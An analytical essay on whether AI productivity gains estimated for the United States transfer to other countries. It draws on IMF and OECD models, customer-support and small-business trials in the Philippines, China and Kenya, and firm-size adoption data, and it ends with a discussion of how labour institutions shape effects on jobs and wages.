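Instead of an adoption forecast, the model uses the IMF's preparedness index, which covers digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. It then calculates how investment, prices and trade respond. In the more optimistic scenario, AI raises GDP after ten years by 5.4% in the United States, 4.4% in the EU and Switzerland, 3.5% in China and 2.7% in low-income countries. In the pessimistic scenario, the gains are about a third as large.

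The earlier exercise can be repeated for China, a manufacturing-heavy economy, and for low-income countries, using the published inputs. The IMF model has three broad sectors: work that can't be traded across borders, ordinary traded goods and services, and a traded sector that relies heavily on AI. In that order, they produce 68%, 16% and 16% of American output, and 60%, 28% and 12% of Chinese output. The table starts with the US inputs and replaces them one after another, weighting sectors by output.

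| Change in the productivity gain | China | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Different sector shares | −6% | −9% |
| Different exposure within each sector | −34% | −35% |
| Different preparedness | −17% | −55% |
| All three together | −48% | −73% |

Sector shares hardly matter in this calculation, which divides the economy into only three sectors. Most of the difference in exposure arises within sectors, because traded industries in China employ a smaller share of their workers in exposed occupations than those in the United States. The IMF uses the same Felten scores for every country, so this difference again comes from reweighting occupations. With 45 sectors, sector mix would probably explain some of what now looks like a difference in occupations.

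The GDP gains differ less between countries than these productivity gains do, presumably because trade and investment spread some of the benefit across borders. The low-income countries have about a quarter of the American productivity gain but half of the American GDP gain.

The results depend mainly on the assumption that gains rise in strict proportion to preparedness. The United States scores 0.77 on the index and low-income countries 0.35, so the gain per unit of exposure is 2.2 times as large in the United States. Nothing in the index shows that this ratio is right. Chaar and colleagues point out that an average like this can't capture obstacles that rule out AI altogether. Someone who can't read gets no use from a written chatbot, however good the country's regulators are. The tenfold gap in ChatGPT use also suggests that the IMF's ratio is too small, at least for now.

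*Will AI Growth Reach the Developing World?* (Björkegren, Lagakos and VanVuren, 2026) is among the newest work on the question. In a separate essay, *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few*, Björkegren describes a mechanism that the OECD and IMF models leave out. Firms in rich countries mostly introduce AI by adding it to the work of existing employees. Managers, professionals and technicians make up 41% of workers in high-income countries but less than 10% in low- and middle-income ones. Firms in these poorer countries therefore have few people to give the tools to, even if the tools are free.

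The argument assumes that AI still needs considerable human guidance. If AI could do knowledge work entirely on its own, a shortage of professionals would become a reason to use it. A small manufacturer that could never afford a design team might have AI design its products. Björkegren is cautious about how much this would be worth, because many businesses in poor countries lack something other than expertise. Smallholder farms in that position would gain little from even a million data scientists. The OECD formula, like the surveys of current tasks, would miss any gains from using AI in place of missing professionals.

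Even a fixed delay in adoption can produce a widening income gap. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving compares this to cyclists reaching a downhill stretch, where a 30-second lead becomes a longer distance as they speed up. If a poorer country stays ten years behind a leader that grows by 2% a year, the leader is 22% richer. If AI raised the leader's growth to 10%, the same delay would make it 2.6 times as rich as the poorer country.

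### Gains and losses through trade

A country that uses little AI can still benefit when its foreign suppliers use it. If AI makes software, insurance and engineering cheaper abroad, firms and households that import them pay less. Filippucci and colleagues included this effect in a trade model with 76 countries and 45 sectors. The model estimates real income per person, which depends on import and export prices as well as domestic productivity. In the medium scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to the growth of real income per person across OECD and G20 countries. Cheaper imports and other foreign effects account for up to half of the gain in the Latin American and central and eastern European members of the OECD.

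But AI also lowers the price of what a country sells. Suppose a country spends 4% of its income on imported business services and earns 8% of its income from exporting similar services. If other countries adopt AI and the world price of these services falls by 10%, the country saves 0.4% of its income on imports but loses 0.8% on exports, leaving it 0.4% poorer. If its own exporters also adopt AI and cut their costs by the same 10%, the loss on exports disappears and the country ends up 0.4% richer.

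Filippucci and colleagues tested this by assuming that one country at a time adopts no AI while all the others do. That country gains only modestly from cheap imports, because its exporters lose ground to competitors with lower prices. Countries that specialise in knowledge-intensive services lose the most competitiveness.

This matters particularly for India and the Philippines. Chaar and colleagues point out that these lower-middle-income countries use AI more, relative to their income, than many rich countries do, and link this to their large exports of information technology and business services. Judged by exposure to AI, they are the poorer countries best placed to gain. They also have the most to lose if foreign clients start using AI for work they now outsource to these countries, as seems to have happened to many freelancers after ChatGPT's release. The trade model may understate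 this risk because it doesn't allow for multinationals bringing customer service back home.

Trade could also help AI spread, since firms may learn from suppliers that already use it. Filippucci and colleagues estimate that strong learning of this kind could triple the productivity gain in some Latin American countries and raise it by 30% to 40% in several central and eastern European ones. They say the effect they assume is substantially larger than earlier research on innovation has found, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

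AI can also affect other countries through exchange rates. In Cerutti and colleagues' model, much of the American gain comes in services that are mostly sold domestically, such as education and healthcare. The prices of these services fall relative to other goods, and the dollar weakens, most of all against the currencies of poorer countries. American exports become cheaper for those countries to buy, but their own exporters find it harder to compete with them.

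### If AI spreads to physical work

All these rankings depend on AI being much better at office work than at manual work. Filippucci and colleagues tried a scenario in which AI combined with robotics also speeds up physical tasks, and it produced larger total gains for the United States. They didn't repeat it for other countries, but the earlier calculation suggests how the ranking would change. If exposure outside the five leading industries doubled from 30% to 60%, Italy's industry mix would lower the American gain by 3% instead of 12%. If physical work became as exposed as office work, the mix of industries would no longer affect the gain.

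Manufacturing countries might move ahead. Cerutti and colleagues note that China's factories could gain more than their measure suggests, because it counts exposed workers but not the robots and machines that AI could improve. The *Global Automation Atlas*, which counts robots, already ranks China above the United States. Baumol's effect would also weaken, because construction, care and restaurant work are among the industries with slow productivity growth that would otherwise take a growing share of spending.

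Adoption would still cause differences between countries, perhaps larger ones, because a robot costs more to install than a chatbot. Chaar and colleagues cite World Bank surveys of firms in 11 countries on whether latecomers can skip a stage of technology. Many firms adopted mobile phones without ever having had a landline, but food-processing firms didn't skip to advanced automation, which required computers and internet access first.

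## Whether productivity gains measured in experiments recur elsewhere

The OECD team's figure of a 30% productivity gain per exposed task is based on a few experiments whose participants were not chosen to represent a country's workforce. If the true gain per task in one country were 15%, the first estimate of that country's overall gain would halve.

Acemoglu's estimate of a 14.4% cost saving rests on even narrower evidence. He averaged the results of two studies to get a labour saving of about 27%, then scaled it down because wages are only part of the cost of a task. One study was an online experiment in which Noy and Zhang gave professionals short writing tasks. The other covered customer-support agents at an American company, most of whom worked in the Philippines. A well-known estimate for the United States therefore already depends partly on a gain measured mostly in a poorer country.

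### Philippine agents with American customers

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large software company. The customers were small businesses in the United States, but 89% of the agents worked elsewhere, and 80% of all agents were in the Philippines.

The company introduced an AI assistant mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, well before ChatGPT. The assistant's supplier had trained one of OpenAI's GPT models further on the company's chats, marking the best agents' chats as examples to follow. The assistant suggested replies and relevant technical documents, which agents could use or ignore.

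Managers decided who got access to the assistant and when, so the study was not a randomised trial, apart from a pilot with about 50 agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in each agent's output after getting access with the change over the same months among agents who did not yet have it. Access raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15%, from about 2.0 to 2.3. The least skilled fifth of agents gained 36%, while the most skilled fifth gained nothing and the quality of their work fell slightly. New agents with the assistant did as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six.

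The 15% gain may be too high an estimate for the United States. The assistant made agents' written English more fluent, especially in the Philippines, where the improvement was larger than among American agents. If better English helped agents solve problems faster, Americans had less to gain. The 15% is an average over all locations, so it doesn't show whether American agents gained less.

The study is good evidence that workers in the Philippines and similar lower-income countries can gain as much from AI as the national models assume. But the agents in the study had unusual jobs, in which they worked in English, an official language of the Philippines, and followed an American company's procedures. A Philippine bank that answers its own customers in Tagalog might see a different gain.

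### Similar work at Alibaba

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a similar assistant at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. The trial covered 5,940 support agents with less than a year's experience, who handled refunds, exchanges and late deliveries. For four weeks in early 2024, about half of them had the assistant, which diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution.

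| | Software support, mostly from the Philippines | Alibaba, China |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a chat | 43 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Effect of access on chat length | −8.5% | −1.1% |
| Time saved per chat | 3.7 minutes | about 5 seconds |
| Customer satisfaction | no clear change | slightly higher |
| Share of problems resolved | no clear change | no clear change |
| Quality of the best agents' work | slightly lower | lower |

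These would count as the same job in an exposure score, but the percentage saving was almost eight times as large in one as in the other. The country is probably not the main reason. Alibaba's assistant helped mainly with identifying the problem, which took only 36 seconds on average. Access shortened that step by 7.9% but made little difference to the rest of the chat, when agents may have to contact a seller or get a solution approved. A chatbot had also already dealt with some requests, and agents could search a library of standard replies.

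Alibaba's agents used the AI's suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using them in every chat, rather than in none, would shorten chats by 4.1%, which is still less than half the reduction at the software company. Chat length is an imperfect measure of output at both companies because agents handle several chats at once. At the software company, agents handled 15% more chats per hour, considerably more than shorter chats alone would produce.

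The size of the gain differed between the two companies, but in both, weaker agents benefited most and the quality of the best agents' work declined. Ni and colleagues found that when Alibaba's top agents used the assistant, they spent longer away from each chat and more of their customers came back within ten minutes.

### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

A support agent gets one suggestion at a time for one customer's problem, whereas someone running a business has to decide which problem to work on and then which advice to follow. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI could help with such decisions in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, a randomised trial of 640 small-business owners in Kenya recruited through Facebook advertisements. The median owner was 26, had a degree and had been in business for a year. Monthly profits mostly ranged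 from $15 to $340.

Half of the owners could ask a GPT-4-based adviser questions over WhatsApp. The researchers had instructed the adviser to tailor its advice to small Kenyan firms, for example by suggesting a savings group instead of venture capital. It usually answered with three to five suggestions. The other owners received a standard business guide. Otis and colleagues then asked both groups about their revenue and profits four times over two months.

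In the Kenyan trial, the average effect was 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16. Earlier experiments on narrower tasks had found gains of up to about 0.40 standard deviations, and the trial was large enough to rule out an average gain of that size.

The average combined two opposite effects. The adviser raised revenue and profits by about 15% for owners whose businesses had done better than the median before the trial, but lowered them by about 8% for the rest, or nearly 10% in the journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. The loss is better established than the gain, because the confidence interval for the stronger businesses just includes zero. Otis and colleagues had registered the comparison in advance, which makes it less likely that they found the difference by trying many subgroups.

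Stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they then made different changes. A statistical model given the owners' messages did no better than chance at telling which group they came from. Among weaker owners, about 39% of those without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising when describing recent changes to their business, compared with 51% of those who had it. Discounts and advertising can both lose money if they don't bring in enough customers. Stronger owners more often made changes that suited their own business, such as finding another source of power during blackouts. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article about the trial in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the researchers add the example of a car-wash owner who began selling cold drinks to waiting customers. This part of the analysis was exploratory and relied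 on the owners' own accounts.

Unlike in customer support, AI widened the gap between strong and weak performers. Kenya may not be the reason, because the task differed as well as the country. Weak business owners in Ohio might also have cut their prices on the adviser's suggestion.

Newer models may do better than the 2023 version of GPT-4. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports that each year of progress in leading models was associated with an 8% fall in the time people needed for consulting, data analysis and management tasks, which would compound to about 22% over three years. But the Kenyan owners had difficulty choosing among suggestions, so getting them faster would not have helped. A newer adviser might help more if it began with questions about a shop's costs and customers.

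Other trials with small businesses are testing different forms of help. Anderson's *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (2026) describes one in Kampala that gives half the participants an AI mentor meant to help them understand their customers and find more demand. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, is working on a pilot with 1,200 owners in Tanzania that combines voice-based training with an AI chatbot. AEA RCT Registry's *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs* (2025) lists a trial, led from a university in Chile, of a short online course on using AI. These trials could show which kinds of help work, but not how much the country matters, because each uses a different tool.

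### One tool in several countries

Trials with programmers come closer to a like-for-like comparison. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines randomised trials of an AI coding assistant among 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers who used the assistant completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be between 6% and 46%.

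Preliminary results on the Innovation Growth Lab's website give separate figures for two of the companies. Developers with access submitted 13% to 22% more code changes a week at Microsoft and 8% to 9% more at Accenture. A Korean-language summary of the study, jaeminson's *(논문 요약) The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work*, places the Microsoft developers mainly in the United States and the Accenture developers in Southeast Asia. The smaller gain at Accenture may have nothing to do with location, since only about 320 developers took part there and the two companies do different kinds of work.

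The widest geographical test so far is *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which covered 31,020 newly posted research papers by scientists in 133 countries and regions. The researchers chose half the papers at random, e-mailed their authors AI-generated comments, and counted how many revised versions appeared within a month. The comments led to about one extra revision for every 200 papers, a 12.6% increase on a very low base.

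The increase was 19.9% for papers whose contacted authors all worked in countries where English is not an official language, and close to zero for the others. This split is by language rather than income, so India and Kenya count as English-speaking, while Germany and Japan do not. The experiment measured whether authors revised their papers, which is not a close measure of productivity.

A larger data set on scientists' output suggests the same, though it lacks random assignment. According to *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026), researchers produced 36% to 60% more papers after they started using language models, depending on the field's preprint archive. Among those whose names and workplaces suggested they were native English speakers, the increase was 24% to 46%. People may turn to AI when they have more papers to write, which could explain some of the increase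 but would not obviously explain the difference between the groups.

### The worker's starting skill

If AI helps the weakest workers most, poorer countries might gain more per task than rich ones, because they have more workers with little training. The customer-support results seem to allow a simple adjustment, with an estimate closer to 36% for countries with many novices and closer to zero for countries with many experts.

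Reweighting the gains by skill level to match another country's workforce wouldn't work, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked customer-support agents against others at the same employer in the same month. An agent in the bottom fifth there may be more skilled than an average agent elsewhere. The gain also depends on how much knowledge the AI can supply that the worker lacks. Agents saved the most time on moderately rare problems, which were common enough in the AI assistant's training data for it to learn but which individual agents had seldom met.

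The Kenyan trial limits the argument further, because less skilled workers have more to learn from AI but can also find it harder to recognise bad suggestions. In customer support, the company had already narrowed the suggestions to replies that tended to work for its own customers, whereas the Kenyan owners had to do that selection themselves. Whether inexperienced workers gain may therefore depend on how much of the selection others have done for them.

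### Local languages and local data

A model can also give worse answers in one country than in another. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, the World Bank reports that a few languages dominate the data used to train AI models, and lists limited support for local languages among the main obstacles to using AI in public services, especially in poorer countries. Studies from 2023 or 2024 that compared chatbots across languages are a poor guide to the current gap, because developers have since replaced the models tested.

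Medicine offers some more recent figures. Mousa (2026), in *AI won't be the next leapfrog miracle*, cites a West African data set on which general-purpose models from 2025 scored under 20% for neglected tropical diseases such as leprosy and yaws. Mousa also describes two specialised tools that did badly away from home:

- A tuberculosis detector flagged only about a quarter of the abnormal X-rays in a South African screening study.
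- A skin-disease app was about 70% accurate on its developers' own, mostly light-skinned data. In Uganda, its five most likely diagnoses included the right one only 17% of the time.

Better general models may not close such gaps if hardly anyone has recorded the cases they would need to learn from. Mousa cites a 2024 survey of doctors in Bangladesh in which only 5% kept digital patient records.

Firms with plenty of records can use them to adapt a model to their own work. Alibaba built its assistant on its own Qwen models, trained on the platform's service chats, so it worked in the customers' language and covered local procedures. The American software company similarly used its own chats. Both experiments therefore measured the effect of AI that had already been adapted to the job. A clinic or a small shop would usually have to use the general model as it is.

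Accuracy is only part of the gain. According to the World Bank, just 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

### Acting on the advice

An Alibaba agent could send the AI's suggestion with one click, but a farmer who learns which fertiliser to use still needs the money to buy it and somewhere to sell the larger harvest. Mousa cites a review which found that farm advice programmes often improved farmers' knowledge and sometimes their practices, but had inconsistent effects on yields and profits. Similarly, AI might find a tumour early in a country where chemotherapy drugs are scarce.

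Management can be an obstacle too. Mousa cites an experiment in which Indian textile firms received free on-site consulting. Their productivity rose by 17%, but slowly, and most firms never adopted the same practices on their own, even though they were freely available. If those factories needed weeks of personal help to change how they worked, written advice from a chatbot would probably have achieved less.

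Productivity gains per task transfer between countries less easily for some tasks than for others. A letter drafted by AI is useful as soon as it is finished, but a diagnosis or a business plan is worth little until someone acts on it. The means to act vary much more between countries than the advice does.

### What a fair test would need

To find out how much productivity gains depend on the country, researchers would have to give the same tool, running the same version of the AI model throughout, to people doing the same task in several countries, and choose at random within each country who gets it. Participants would also need to take the same skills test at the start, since rankings within each workplace can't be compared between countries.

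Such a test needs far more people than a test of whether AI helps at all. Suppose researchers repeated the programming study in two countries, each time with 4,867 developers and a standard error of 10.3 points. The standard error of the difference between the countries would be

**√(10.3² + 10.3²) ≈ 14.6 percentage points**

so the two gains would have to differ by about 29 points to be statistically distinguishable. If AI raised output by 26% in one country and by nothing in the other, the test would miss the difference more often than not.

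Customer support is a better choice because companies record every chat. Alibaba's trial could detect a change of 1.1% in four weeks. The software company in the Philippine study already had workers in several countries doing the same job with the same tool for the same customers, and the main thing missing was random assignment. A multinational with support centres in places such as Manila, Kraków and Dallas could first run a trial in which all of them serve the same English-speaking customers. This would show how much the gain depends on the workers and their offices. It could then repeat the trial with each centre serving local customers in their own language. Comparing the two rounds would show how much of the gain is lost when the language and customers also change.

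## Firm size, self-employment and informality

A large firm can spread the cost of introducing AI over thousands of workers, while a family business may have only five. Adoption rates and productivity gains estimated in an economy of large firms may therefore be wrong for an economy where most people work in small firms or for themselves, even if they do the same tasks.

### Costs that don't shrink with the firm

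Some of the costs of using AI hardly depend on how many people will use it. A firm has to put its records into a form software can read, connect the AI to them and change who does what. Suppose this costs $50,000 and then saves $1,200 a year per worker. A firm with 500 workers recovers the money in a month, but a firm with five needs more than eight years. A small firm would probably choose something simpler and cheaper, but would also get less from it.

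Many small firms also lack the systems that such AI would use. The Brussels Times' *Large firms dominate EU e-business adoption, leaving small ones far behind* reports that in 2025, 41% of small EU firms and 89% of large ones used enterprise resource planning software, which keeps records such as orders, stock and accounts in one place. For business intelligence software, which analyses data to support decisions, the figures were 11% and 69%.

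Reorganising work can also reduce output before increasing it. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), a study of manufacturers in 2017 and 2021, found that industrial AI lowered productivity and profits at first and raised them later. Older businesses had the largest early losses. A large company can pay specialists to manage the change and can wait for the gains, but a small workshop may not have the staff or savings to do this.

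### Adoption rates by firm size

The official American figures come from a survey that the U.S. Census Bureau runs every two weeks. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of businesses were using AI in early May 2026, and LendingTree gives the Bureau's rates for seven size classes. For Europe, Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026* (2026) gives 2024 rates by firm size from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office.

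| Employees | US firms using AI, May 2026 | EU firms using AI, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 19.0% | not covered |
| 5–9 | 19.5% | not covered |
| 10–19 | 19.4% | 11% (10–49 employees) |
| 20–49 | 21.3% | |
| 50–99 | 25.8% | 21% (50–249 employees) |
| 100–249 | 32.0% | |
| 250 or more | 37.3% | 41% |

Both sets of rates have risen since. The overall EU rate was about 13% in 2024, according to *AI on the rise among European businesses* (Dell'Anna and Yilmaz, 2025), and rose to 20% in 2025. That year, the rate was 16.4% in Italy and 42% in Denmark, according to Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026). In the United States, the July 2026 rates were 20.8% for the smallest firms and 38.8% for the largest, according to a summary of Census data in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME's 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*.

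The American and European columns are not comparable, even apart from their dates. Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, while the Census Bureau includes the smallest employers. Eurostat gives each firm a list of AI technologies, from speech recognition to autonomous robots, and counts the firm if it uses any of them. The Bureau asks one general question about AI use in the past two weeks. Eurostat asks for a reply from whoever is responsible for the firm's IT, while the Bureau doesn't specify who should reply. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", so its older rates are much lower.

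Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, estimated how much the definitions matter. In early 2025, 7% of American firms and 4% of EU firms used AI in production. They projected that about 34% of American firms would count as users under Eurostat's broad definition, based on the relationship between production use and any use in Europe. Only 17% of firms reported using AI in response to the Bureau's own broad question that November, and leaving out firms with fewer than ten employees did not close the gap. The projection assumes that American firms divide their AI use between production and other purposes much as European firms do. Even so, two headline rates of about 20% are not evidence that AI use is equally common among American and EU firms.

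### Reweighting by firm size

A national AI adoption rate that counts every firm equally is a poor guide to workers' experience. Firms with at least 50 employees make up 5% of American firms but employ almost three-quarters of workers, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026). Without these larger firms, the share of firms using AI would fall only from 19.8% to about 19.3%.

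A better comparison weights each size class by its employment. The table applies the American adoption rates to Allen's figures for the United States and to an invented small-firm economy. The invented economy's employment shares are assumptions, chosen to resemble a country such as Italy, where small firms employ most private-sector workers. The 20% for the first class is a rounded average of the figures for the four smallest classes above.

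| Employees | Firms using AI | US workers | Workers in the small-firm economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 20% | 26.6% | 65% |
| 50–99 | 25.8% | 7.6% | 7% |
| 100–249 | 32.0% | 9.7% | 8% |
| 250 or more | 37.3% | 56.2% | 20% |
| **Share of workers whose firm uses AI** | | **31%** | **25%** |

The American result is close to the 32% that *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports from Census data for the previous winter. The result for the small-firm economy is about a fifth lower, although its firms are just as likely to use AI as American firms of the same size.

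European rates produce a wider gap because they rise more steeply with firm size. If firms with fewer than ten employees had the same 11% rate as those with 10 to 49, the 2024 EU rates would give 30% for the American distribution and 18.5% for the other, which is more than a third lower. The importance of firm size therefore depends heavily on which country's rates are used.

In early 2026, Bick and colleagues found that 43% of American workers and 26% of Italian workers used generative AI in their jobs, so the Italian rate was 40% lower. Firm size explains less of that difference than the two calculations imply, which is between half and almost all of it. Large firms are more common in some industries than in others, and the calculations include any effect of industry in the effect of size.

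Bick and colleagues decomposed the gap in AI use between American and European workers by age, education, sex, occupation, industry and workplace size. On average, workers in six European countries were 10.9 percentage points less likely to use AI than Americans. Differences in these characteristics explained 6.1 points of the gap, including 4 points from industry, occupation and workplace size together. Since those 4 points also reflect industry and occupation, firm size alone probably explains well under two-fifths of the average gap, though its share could be larger in Italy.

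The method also assumes that firms of the same size behave alike everywhere. In the United States, 53% of workers in establishments with more than 250 employees use AI, compared with 26% in those with fewer than ten. The difference is smaller in Germany, France and Italy. American workers in the smallest establishments are no more likely to use AI than their European counterparts, so the American lead comes from larger workplaces. Among these rich countries, American rates seem to transfer better for very small firms than for large ones.

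### European firms matched with American ones

The gains from using AI may depend on firm size even more than adoption does. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements and the European Investment Bank, examines this with 2019 to 2024 survey data from about 12,000 EU firms and 800 American firms a year. Firms report whether they use "big data analytics and artificial intelligence", so much of the technology covered is older than ChatGPT.

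A direct comparison of users and non-users would be misleading because productive firms may be more likely to adopt AI in the first place. Aldasoro and colleagues therefore replaced each European firm's own decision with the decisions of similar American firms:

1. They matched each EU firm with five American firms in the same sector and size class. The matched firms were similar in investment per employee, innovation, use of bonds or shares to raise money, and use of a formal system to monitor performance.
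2. They counted the EU firm as an AI adopter if most of the five American firms used AI, whatever the EU firm did itself.
3. They compared the sales per employee of these predicted adopters with those of other EU firms, allowing for size, age, assets, debt, profits, recent investment, country, sector and year.

Predicted adopters had about 4% higher productivity and no fewer employees. The standard error is 1.9 percentage points, so the true difference could plausibly be from just above zero to nearly 8%. When productivity is measured by value added per employee instead of sales per employee, the estimate is 3.4% and only marginally significant.

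Aldasoro and colleagues interpret the 4% as the effect of AI, on the grounds that American firms' decisions don't depend on European conditions. But a European firm's predicted AI use depends on its own characteristics. A firm that innovates and monitors its performance is matched with American firms that do the same, and those firms more often use AI. Innovation and monitoring could raise productivity without any AI, and the listed controls include neither. Good management may therefore account for some of the 4%.

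The results by size are:

| Employees | Estimated effect on productivity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 | −5.9% | 6.8 |
| 10–49 | −4.1% | 4.6 |
| 50–249 | 4.0% | 2.4 |
| 250 or more | 7.9% | 2.4 |

Only the estimate for large firms is clearly different from zero. The negative estimates for small firms have margins of error wide enough to include moderate gains, so they don't show that AI harms those firms. The 12-point difference between large firms and those with 10 to 49 employees is more than twice its standard error of about 5, so it is probably not due to chance. The gain was also larger in firms that invested more in training or in software and data.

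This pattern would make firm size matter much more for output than for adoption. If small firms gain nothing and medium and large adopters gain 4.0% and 7.9%, the American adoption rates above give an average gain, weighted by employment, of about 1.9% in the United States and 0.8% in the small-firm economy. The small-firm economy's productivity gain is therefore almost three-fifths lower, although its adoption rate was only a fifth lower. Both gains would be somewhat higher if weighted by output, because large firms usually produce more per worker.

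### Exposure without an employer

In many low-income countries, most people work for themselves or in unregistered family businesses. An exposure score can still describe their tasks, but exposure has different consequences when there is no employer to reorganise those tasks.

The same AI exposure score can imply job losses in an office but spare time for a self-employed market trader. Suppose AI can take over 40% of the work in an office with ten clerks. The employer can combine the remaining work into six jobs and dismiss four people. If AI takes over the same share of the trader's work, such as accounts, orders and messages to suppliers, there is no employee to dismiss. The trader gains free hours, but her income rises only if she can find more customers or other paid work.

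Self-employed people can still lose work to AI, as freelancers on online marketplaces did after ChatGPT's release. Someone paid to fill in forms for customers outside a government office will earn less if those customers can ask a chatbot instead. Falling demand takes a little income from everyone in the trade, so the loss would appear in earnings before it appeared in employment figures. The distinction between automation and augmentation assumes that someone decides whether to keep the worker, so it is a poor guide to who will gain.

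Informality further limits the use of AI. A business without written accounts has little for AI to analyse, and its owner may not want digital records that a tax inspector could read. The owner may also be unable to borrow for equipment. These limits do not change the tasks listed under the owner's occupation code, so a reweighted score will not reflect them.

Official adoption rates mostly leave out the self-employed. Bonney and colleagues explain that the Census Bureau's survey covers only businesses with employees and excludes farms. Eurostat's survey has a higher minimum firm size. The omission is modest in the United States, but either survey's coverage rules would exclude most workers in a low-income country. If a quarter of that country's workers were in covered firms, and 30% of those were in firms using AI, the published figure would be 30%. The share of all workers would be 7.5%,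 plus any self-employed people who used AI on their own.

This may help to reconcile two findings in the World Bank's 2026 World Development Report. AI adoption among firms in developing countries has risen sharply to match the American rate, yet developing countries still lag in adopting AI, and lower exposure explains only part of the lag. Firms covered by business surveys can catch up even if the many people outside those firms do not.

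The World Bank's Firm-level Adoption of Technology survey, which Chaar and colleagues cite, found that firms could adopt mobile phones without first having landlines, but needed computers before they could adopt advanced automation. Firms can likewise use a chatbot on a phone without having computers, whereas AI that manages stock or checks invoices is more likely to need them.

*AI Adoption in Developing Countries* by Cirera, Comin, Cruz and Lee, a background paper for the World Bank's 2026 report, likewise draws lessons for AI from earlier advanced digital technologies. The report concludes that firms that already had complementary digital technology adopted AI quickly. It also finds that a firm's capabilities, productivity, access to markets and past innovation predict whether it uses AI and how sophisticated that use is. A small informal business is likely to be weak in all of these areas.

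### The argument that chatbots favour small firms

Most of the argument so far concerns AI that a firm has to connect to its data and fit into its procedures, but a firm can use a chatbot without doing either. The owner of a three-person firm can use one to draft a contract, translate an e-mail or design an advertisement, tasks that a large firm already has specialists to do. Dinlersoz suggests in *Is AI Use Increasing Among Small Businesses?* that generative AI may therefore change the old pattern of large firms having most of the advanced technology.

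Some American evidence supports this. The Census rates are almost the same for firms of all sizes up to 20 employees, whereas a large fixed cost should leave the smallest firms well behind. Allen reports that in a November 2025 survey of executives, the use of language models was similar in all but the largest firms. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* finds that firms that don't plan to use AI mostly give a reason other than cost. The most common is that AI doesn't apply to their business, followed by not knowing what it can do.

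Workers also use AI in firms that have not formally adopted it. Bonney and colleagues found that employees used AI for work in 23% of American firms, while 18% of firms reported using it in a business function. The difference probably exaggerates unofficial use, because the question about employees covered six months and the one about firms covered two weeks. Surveys of workers, like the one Henseke used for 35 European countries, can detect this use more directly.

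It is less clear whether small firms are catching up. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *New Advocacy Article Highlights Small Businesses Closing the AI Adoption Gap* (2025) reported that AI use among firms with fewer than 250 employees had risen from 6.3% to 8.8% in six months, which put them about a year behind large firms. Those figures came from the Census Bureau's older, narrower question about AI use. Under the new question, use rose between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller firms. From May to July, the gap between the smallest and largest firms stayed at about 18 percentage points.

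Part of that gap is arithmetic. If each worker independently has a 2% chance of using AI, the chance that a firm has at least one user is

**1 − 0.98ⁿ**

where n is the number of workers. This gives 10% for a firm with five workers and 99% for one with 250, although workers in both are equally likely to use AI. Real firms don't report every individual user, but a large firm can count as an adopter because of one department, while a sole owner who uses a chatbot every day has changed the whole business.

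The World Bank finds wider gaps in AI use for more complex applications, and between smaller and larger firms. Small firms may therefore nearly match large ones in using AI for drafting and translation but fall behind in using it across the whole business. Aldasoro and colleagues' data mostly cover earlier technology, so they can't be used to determine how much the simpler uses are worth. In the Kenyan trial, free access to a chatbot adviser through WhatsApp removed almost all of the fixed cost, but the average owner still saw no measurable gain.

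## Labour institutions and the effect on jobs and wages

If two firms of the same size save the same number of hours with AI, one may dismiss staff while the other shortens the working week, retrains people or leaves vacancies unfilled. The choice depends partly on labour institutions such as dismissal law, collective bargaining, works councils, minimum wages and occupational licensing. If these institutions have a large effect, an American estimate of AI's effect on employment won't apply to Germany, even if exposure and adoption are the same in both countries.

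### Why the same saving can have different results

Dismissal law makes it expensive to cut staff quickly, but an employer can also shrink by not replacing people who leave. The time this takes is

**years = ln(1 − cut) ÷ ln(1 − annual turnover)**

Suppose 10% of a firm's clerks leave each year. If AI lets the firm manage with 10% fewer clerks, it can reach that number in a year by not replacing those who leave. If AI lets it manage with 40% fewer, this takes almost five years, and the firm has a strong reason to dismiss people if the law makes that cheap. Dismissal law should therefore matter mainly for large reductions. When firms rely on turnover, the loss falls on people they would otherwise have hired. An employer who expects to keep paying the same clerks may also decide not to introduce AI, or introduce it and move them to other work.

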